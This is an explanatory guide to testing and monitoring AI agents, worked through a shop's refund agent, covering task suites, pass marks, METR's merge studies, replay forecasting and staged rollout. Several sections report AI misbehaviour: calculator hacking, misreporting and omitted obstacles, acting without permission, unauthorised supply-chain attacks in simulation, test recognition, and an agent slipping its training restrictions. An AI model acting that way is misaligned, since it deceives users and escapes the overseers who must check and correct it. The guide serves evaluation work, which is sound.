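Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A small sample is enough at first because each change to a new agent usually has a large effect. A mature agent improves in smaller steps, so its developers need more tasks and harder ones. The shop could begin with the checks its staff already make by hand before each release, then work through bug reports and complaints, starting with the problems that did the most harm. If a customer complained about a refund for the wrong order, staff would recreate the order in the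 mock database and write down how the run should have ended.

Complaints reveal only the failures that someone noticed. The customer in run B was genuine and got her 40 dollars, so she had no reason to complain about the skipped identity check. The shop therefore also needs at least one task for each of its written rules.

Some tasks should require the agent to act and others should require it not to. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, some questions needed a search, such as one about the weather, and others didn't, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind would have favoured a model that searched for almost everything. The shop could write its refund tasks in pairs that differ by a single fact, so that the order qualifies in one task and the return period ended yesterday in the other. It should give credit only when an agent passes both, because an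 agent that pays everyone or refuses everyone can pass one of them without applying the rule.

Developers also need to keep capability and regression suites separate. A capability suite measures what the agent is still learning to do, so its pass rate should start low. A regression suite checks that the agent can still do what it did before, so its pass rate should be nearly 100 percent. Once the agent has mastered a capability task, developers can move it to the regression suite. Suppose the shop has 40 capability tasks and 60 regression tasks, and a new version raises the capability pass rate from 30 to 50 percent but lowers the regression pass rate from 100 to 90 percent. The combined score rises from 72 to 74 percent, even though the agent now fails six tasks that customers rely on.

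A capability suite stops being useful when agents pass nearly all of it or when its tasks are too short to show an improvement. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's single-attempt coding tests did not show the model's gains on longer tasks. Anthropic sells the model and so has an interest in this explanation, but Qodo did go on to build a new set of tests.

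The results apply only to the agent that the shop tested. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs measurements from the exact configuration in use. If a developer changes the prompt, policy, model, tools or workflow, they have to document the change and retest whatever it affects. A regression suite makes retesting routine. It can also catch side effects, such as when a new paragraph about exchanges changes how the agent handles refunds.

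### Setting pass marks from the cost of failure

The shop has to turn "nearly 100 percent" into a number before it runs the tests. Suppose it runs each of its 50 regression tasks five times. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time would pass all 250 runs only 8 percent of the time, so requiring a perfect result would usually block a good agent. If the shop instead stops a release to investigate whenever more than six runs fail, it will stop that agent about 1 percent of the time and an agent that has slipped to 95 percent about 97 percent of the time.

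This calculation assumes that every task has the same success rate. If an update breaks one task completely and leaves the rest perfect, only five runs fail and the shop misses the problem. The shop should therefore also investigate any task that fails most of its runs.

The k in pass^k, the number of successes required in a row, depends on how soon someone would catch a failure. A sensible choice is the number of runs the agent completes before a person checks its work. If staff review refunds in batches of 20 and want a 95 percent chance that the whole batch is right, the agent has to succeed on 99.74 percent of refunds. If they review each refund before the money leaves, k is 1 and a 95 percent success rate meets the same target, but reviewing takes more staff time. To estimate pass^20 directly, the shop would need at least 20 runs of each task.

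To set a limit on rule violations, the shop can start with the violation rate at which the agent breaks even. If the agent saves 1 dollar of staff time per refund, and a skipped identity check costs an average of 100 dollars in fraud, leaked account details and complaints, that rate is 1 percent. The shop should aim well below it, because customers bear part of the cost without having agreed to it. It should also apply the identity-check gate to the whole release as well as to single runs, so that any violation in testing blocks the launch until staff have found and fixed the cause.

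### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the agent commits no violations in 300 independent runs. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper bound on p, with 95 percent confidence, is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 3/300 = 1%`

An agent that breaks a rule in 1 percent of its runs would still complete 300 test runs without a violation about one time in twenty. If the shop handles 10,000 refunds a day, a clean test therefore can't rule out about 100 violations a day. The true number may be zero, but 300 runs are too few to show it.

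| Runs without a violation | Upper bound on the rate | Daily violations not ruled out, at 10,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

With the costs assumed above, 300 clean runs are just enough to show that violations won't cost more than the agent saves. One violation in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the violation rate to 1.6 percent, and two raise it to 2.1 percent. Stronger evidence soon becomes expensive. Runs in the Princeton-led study of nine benchmarks cost about 2 dollars each, and at that price 30,000 runs would cost around 55,000 dollars.

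The bound also depends on what share of violations the grader catches. If it catches only half, the bound after 300 clean runs is 2 percent instead of 1 percent. The bound doesn't hold if the agent behaves better because it has recognised the test, or if the runs repeat a few easy requests that don't represent what customers ask.

The shop can learn more from the same number of runs by concentrating them where it expects violations. Suppose 2 percent of customers, or 200 a day, press the agent to skip the identity check. After 300 clean runs with such customers, the shop can put an upper bound of about two a day on violations in that group. It has learned nothing about the other 9,800 requests, so this approach works best when the shop has good reason to think the agent breaks the rule mainly under pressure.

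### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

Researchers have compared test results with the judgement of people who would have to use the work. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the hidden tests in 38 percent of runs. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that a project could merge into its code without further work.

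Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. Only one had a fault in its core function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original tasks took. The sample is tiny, and the estimates are rough and came from METR's own researchers rather than the projects' maintainers.

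METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is stronger evidence because four active maintainers reviewed the changes. They covered three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. Of the 296 AI-written changes they reviewed, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. These came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or didn't fix the bug.

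The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR used this figure to adjust for the maintainers' strictness, so an agent with an acceptance rate of 34 percent would get an adjusted score of 50 percent. After this adjustment, the benchmark scores were still 24 percentage points higher on average than the maintainer scores.

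The human baseline rests on a sample of only 47, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 percent. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Even at 54 percent, the gap would be roughly 15 points. METR also found signs that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best available at their release.

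The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

These results are consistent with OpenAI's audits, which found benchmark tests that reject correct fixes, because a test can be too strict about one detail and still fail to check whether the code is readable. In METR's small check of changes that had failed the tests, maintainers would have accepted a fix for only one of 27 issues, so overly strict tests explain little of the gap in that sample.

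The shop could run a similar comparison by asking its refund staff to review a random sample of passed runs and say whether they would have handled each one the same way. It should mix in some refunds handled by people, since the staff may reject some of those too.

### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can also test a new model on past user conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Model judges then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After release, the same judges graded real conversations with the new model so the team could check its forecasts.

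The team compared the replays with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had caused problems before. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the existing tests did so in 7 of 13.

For GPT-5.4, the replays did less well against a much simpler forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The replay predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds but no better overall. They were closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can't know before release which cases those will be.

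The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

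Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on data that may have changed since the original conversation, and an untested agent shouldn't act on live systems. Williams and colleagues addressed this by having a language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. To help it, the model had the original results, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past calls, and read-only access to network services. A second model then saw a real and a simulated version of each run and tried to pick the real one. It mistakenly picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the first model had none of this help and 49.5 percent when it had all of it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

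That result shows that the replays looked real to one model. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones when the team replayed it on its own earlier traffic. But forecasting how a new agent will behave is a harder test, and the team checked such forecasts against later use only for chat.

When asked, GPT-5.2 also classed only about 5 percent of the replayed conversations as evaluations, about the same share as for real conversations, compared with 99 to 100 percent of runs from conventional tests.

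Even a very large replay can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from situations where failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. The shop might similarly include a larger share of pushy customers in its tests.

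The shop could replay its own customers' messages against a mock payment service. It would have to test one reply at a time, because the customers' later messages responded to the old agent.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month because of how the model behaved in internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas, although it had improved in others.

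Jain described a trade-off between making a model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it within its authority. A score based only on completed tasks would hide this trade-off.

One good test of conduct isn't enough, as an earlier result shows. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in a simulation. Both results can be correct because the tests presented different opportunities. A developer who tests only for a repeat of the last incident may therefore miss other kinds of unauthorised action.

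OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the new model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests.

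OpenAI therefore released a model with a reporting weakness after holding back its predecessor partly over how it reported its work. The company may have judged the new weakness milder, since leaving out an obstacle can be less serious than claiming an action that never happened. It may also have accepted more risk. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't settle this because it doesn't show how GPT-6.2 differs from the version OpenAI held back. If developers published their pass marks before testing, outsiders could check whether a release met them.

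### Staged rollout and monitoring

In a staged rollout, a developer gives the agent to a few users first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. If the shop sends 1 percent of its traffic to the agent, the agent handles 100 refunds a day. An agent that breaks the identity rule in 1 percent of runs will then cause about three violations in three days, and the shop has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A full launch would have caused about 300 in the same time. The three days provide as much evidence as 300 sandbox runs, but real customers bear the harm from any violations.

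OpenAI staged its release of GPT-6 Astra. According to the Dukakis Institute, the model had to pass an alignment evaluation and complete a restricted period before staff could use it as a coding agent, with its full trajectories monitored. For the public release, OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers before expanding access through the Daybreak Blue programme.

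Anthropic describes production monitoring as reactive, because problems reach users before the developer knows about them. The damage depends on how quickly someone acts. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. At 10,000 refunds a day, the shop's agent would pay about 1,000 refunds in that time. The shop should therefore have code block any refund without a successful identity check, rather than rely on staff to respond to an alert.

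Monitoring is harder where no code can check the result, since real requests come without a goal state. Customer feedback helps, but Anthropic warns that it is sparse and weighted towards severe problems. The shop could also run an A/B test, which compares two versions of the agent on live traffic. This measures what happens to real customers but can take days or weeks. Staff should record the number of refunds along with the number of violations, because three violations in 1,000 refunds are a far more serious sign than three in 100,000. They can also turn each new failure into a regression task.

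### Official guidance on testing

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Pan and colleagues describe its four functions, which the shop could apply to its agent:

- Govern means assigning responsibility, for example by naming who may approve a release or a change to the prompt.
- Map means describing the setting, including the customers, the tools and the ways a refund can go wrong.
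- Measure covers testing before release and monitoring afterwards.
- Manage means reducing the risks that the measurements reveal and continuing to improve the system.

The framework leaves the acceptable level of risk to each organisation, so the shop has to decide for itself whether one unverified refund in 1,000 is too many. NIST has also published a first public draft of a testing method called TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). Evaluators state their objectives, build evaluations for their setting, take the measurements and then question the evidence. In that last stage, the shop would ask whether its 300 clean runs included anyone who tried to persuade the agent to skip the identity check.
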